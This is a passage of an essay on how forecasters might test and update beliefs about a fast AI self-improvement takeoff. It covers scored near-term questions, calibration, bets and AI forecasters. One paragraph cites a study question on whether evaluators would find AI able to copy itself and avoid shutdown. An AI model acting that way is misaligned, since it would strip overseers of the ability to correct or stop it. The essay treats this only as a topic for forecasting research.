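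The test assumes that the later credence will be better informed. Someone afraid of flying knows that she will think a crash more likely once she is on board, but she should not raise her estimate now for that reason. Carlsmith also warns against defending an old number for the sake of consistency. If Ruth decides next year that 20% is right, she should say so, even though her old 1% implied that she would almost certainly never reach 20%.

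### Questions that resolve within a year

Leo and Ruth can't score a forecast for 2035 until then, but they can each say what they expect to see sooner. Suppose they write four statements in December 2026 and agree on a judge who will mark each one true or false at the end of 2027. The arrows show how each person's credence in the jump would change.

| By the end of 2027 | Leo's chance | If true | If false | Ruth's chance | If true | If false |
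|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessors find a leading company improving its models at least four times as fast as before October 2025 | 60% | 90 → 96% | 90 → 81% | 5% | 1 → 10% | 1 → 0.5% |
| AI does more than half of a leading company's research tasks without human help | 70% | 90 → 93% | 90 → 83% | 10% | 1 → 4% | 1 → 0.7% |
| A company's software efficiency doubles faster in each half of 2027 than in the half-year before, with no extra computing power for research | 50% | 90 → 97% | 90 → 83% | 3% | 1 → 15% | 1 → 0.6% |
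| A company builds three successive models within three months, each doing most of the work on the next | 40% | 90 → 96% | 90 → 86% | 2% | 1 → 10% | 1 → 0.8% |

Every row passes the expected-update test. In the first, for example, Leo's average is 0.6 × 96% + 0.4 × 81%, or 90%.

The statements test different parts of the case for a fast takeoff. The first is about overall speed. The second resembles a trigger proposed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which advises governments to rethink their assumptions of slow progress if AI automates more than half of AI research. The third is the most direct test of whether research can accelerate on a fixed supply of chips. The fourth is about how long each round of improvement takes, which matters most for a takeoff that lasts only weeks.

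Learning whether the first statement is true would also help an onlooker decide whom to believe. If it is true, that result was 12 times as probable under Leo's forecast as under Ruth's. If it is false, that result was about 2.4 times as probable under Ruth's forecast as under Leo's. The onlooker should not multiply such ratios across all four statements, because one fact about AI research could determine whether several of them are true.

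Even good questions may resolve only a small part of a disagreement. The participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' project searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and shift their views on catastrophe. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair. Popular topics, including the near-term economic effects of AI and progress in many of its abilities, mattered less. Leo and Ruth should therefore prefer questions about the feedback loop to questions about test scores or company revenue.

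*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows a simple way to write such questions. For each of five areas, including mathematics and video games, it names one task that AI seemed about 80% likely to do by the end of the year and a harder one that seemed about 20% likely. If those estimates were well calibrated, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Ten outcomes are too few to measure calibration well, but the method makes forecasters state which results would show that progress was slower or faster than they expected.

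### Wrong models, shared errors and disputed words

Widening their ranges left Leo at 70% and Ruth at 17%, and more practice would not make them agree. They still disagree because their best guesses for r differ. Leo thinks AI research resembles past work on computer vision, and Ruth thinks it resembles work on computer chess. A course can teach them to be less sure of either comparison, but they can't learn from it which one is better. If neither is any good, both ranges are centred on the wrong value.

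The participants in the 2023 project differed in the same way. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and the worried group from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both could say they were using history as a guide, as calibration courses recommend. Both also thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically valuable mental work by 2100. Yet the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

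Neither practice nor averaging does much to correct a mistake that everyone shares. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year at 5%, and AI solved one in September.

People may also rely on one another's judgment. For both groups in Rosenberg and colleagues' project, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds. Following well-informed peers is often sensible, but it can spread one person's mistake through a whole group.

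Even an honest record of forecasts can be impossible to score if people disagree about what the terms mean. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, quotes a forecast from 1964 that automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear whether a chess program would count, or a program that does well only on IQ tests. Leo and Ruth have the same problem with "ten years of progress", since a model could make ten years' worth of gains in mathematics and only two years' worth in biology. Training can teach them to notice such ambiguities, but they still have to agree on a measure, and the best measure of AI in 2026 may be useless by 2035.

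### Forecasts over decades

Muehlhauser learned little from past exercises about how well people forecast events at least ten years ahead. Many forecasts were too vague to judge, and forecasters seldom stated probabilities. Most exercises didn't compare forecasters with a simple rule, so he couldn't tell whether the questions were hard. Even the organisers of the best-known exercises seemed never to have checked the results. The Good Judgment Project avoided most of these faults, but its questions were mostly short-range. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere (2023) likewise argues that people who excel at short-range forecasting are an imperfect fit for long-range questions about AI.

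Some better evidence has since come from *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), which scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Participants predicted which countries would openly become nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which borders would change. The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better.

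| Subject | Specialists | Others | Added error for each further year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

On nuclear weapons, specialists were more accurate than other participants, and their forecasts for 10 and 25 years ahead easily beat always predicting no change. Their advantage over other participants came almost entirely from discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't, since both groups were already well calibrated. On borders, specialists had no advantage, and errors grew 2.5 times as fast as on nuclear weapons. Knowledge can therefore improve forecasts 25 years ahead, but only on some subjects, and this study doesn't show whether AI is one of them.

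The study was also small, with 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and 15 of them counted as nuclear specialists. The scale had no step between 0 and 10%, so 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-changing subjects that forecasters had a fair chance of predicting. About 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change within 25 years, but there is no comparable record for rapid AI self-improvement.

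People often fail to see how small risks add up over long horizons, which is one error that practice can correct. Tetlock and colleagues point out that an event with a 1% chance each year, independently of other years, has a 63% chance of happening within a century. If Ruth means her 1% as the chance of the jump in any one year, her figure for the nine years from 2027 to 2035 should be 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6%.

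### Whether training should lower belief in foom

Calibration training usually makes people less confident, but this can raise their credence in foom as well as lower it. Ruth is confident that the jump won't happen, so if she became less confident, her credence in it would rise.

Whether calibration training lowers a community's average credence in foom depends on its members' starting credences. Suppose Leo and Ruth both learn from practice that their odds are too extreme, and that taking the square root would correct them. Leo's odds of 9 to 1 for foom become 3 to 1, so his credence falls from 90% to 75%. Ruth's odds of 99 to 1 against become about 10 to 1 against, so her credence rises from 1% to 9%. In a group of three people like Leo and seven like Ruth, the average credence would rise slightly, from 28% to 29%.

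Besides reducing confidence, good courses teach people to start from base rates, but the training gives no reason to prefer one reference class for foom over another. One possible class is past machines, and it counts against foom because no machine has ever improved itself far beyond human ability.

It also doesn't make 50% the natural answer for someone who is unsure, since 1% can be a reasonable probability for a claim as detailed as foom in the 2008 sense. Always teaching people to be less sure can make underconfidence worse, as the intelligence analysts' results suggest. Leo and Ruth both hold extreme views, which require unusually good evidence. Practice can show them that they lack it, but they need evidence about AI to work out what probability to hold instead.

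### Bets

A bet makes people state a claim precisely, set a deadline and risk something on being right. It can also expose inconsistent expectations. One of Carlsmith's examples involves a ticket that pays $100 if an AI catastrophe occurs. A person agrees to sell the ticket for $30 if a certain alarming AI appears, because she thinks the ticket would then be worth $20. When the AI appears, it frightens her so much that she values the ticket at $50, and she has to sell it at a loss.

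Carlsmith has to assume the ticket can pay out. A catastrophe might kill both bettors, and even a harmless foom might make money worthless or close the courts that enforce contracts. Leo would then gain little by winning, so an ordinary bet on foom gives him little reason to reveal what he thinks.

The sceptic can avoid part of this problem by paying first. Suppose Ruth gives Leo $100 now, and he promises her $300 at the start of 2036 if there has been no jump. Leo expects to repay $30 on average, while Ruth expects to receive $297. Both think the deal is favourable, and Leo can spend the money while it is still worth something. But Ruth has to trust him to have $300 nine years later, even though his beliefs give him little reason to save it. Leaving interest aside, his acceptance also shows only that he thinks the jump is more than two-thirds likely, so his credence could be 70% or 90%.

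Bets on the statements for 2027 are easier to settle. Leo should accept even odds that outside assessors will find a fourfold speed-up, because he gives it 60%, and Ruth should gladly take the other side. If Leo loses, he may still reasonably keep most of his belief about 2035, because the bet was only about 2027.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that rival schools of thought bet their reputations instead of money. Each side would agree in advance how far particular results should change its mind, and a public scorecard would record whether it did as agreed. Leo and Ruth already have the necessary figures in their table. They would not need a large payment, but they would still need a judge. The method also works only for results that come early enough for people to act on them.

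### AI forecasters

AI systems could give Leo and Ruth an outside opinion on far more questions than human experts have time to answer. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were probably level with superforecasters on the institute's own test. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025. According to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points by summer 2026, which could easily be luck. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual system.

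The AI team may still differ from the humans even though the result was too close to separate them. In *FutureEval Spring Results*, the 95% interval for spring 2026 ran from the AI team being almost five points behind to its being more than two points ahead. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many questions on the institute's test can be settled with sports databases or climate records, and that some systems may be copying market prices. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but copied prices would indeed add no new information. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks AI is now close to the best human forecasters. He works with an AI forecasting company, and he acknowledges that the systems sometimes misapply probability or are too confident in their reasoning.

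AI forecasters' weaknesses matter more for foom than for elections or sport. A question such as "if AI automates AI research, how fast will progress then be?" is conditional, and Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts told him that, as of November 2026, the systems were probably still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, like everyone else, so their agreement with human forecasters isn't strong independent support.

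Leo and Ruth could still ask several systems about each of the four statements for 2027 and how each answer should change the chance of a jump by 2035. If the systems gave the first statement a 25% chance, both would have reason to reconsider their 60% and 5%. They could also check whether the systems' answers pass the expected-update test. They will be able to score the answers about 2027 within about a year, but a system's forecast for 2035 will take as long to check as their own.
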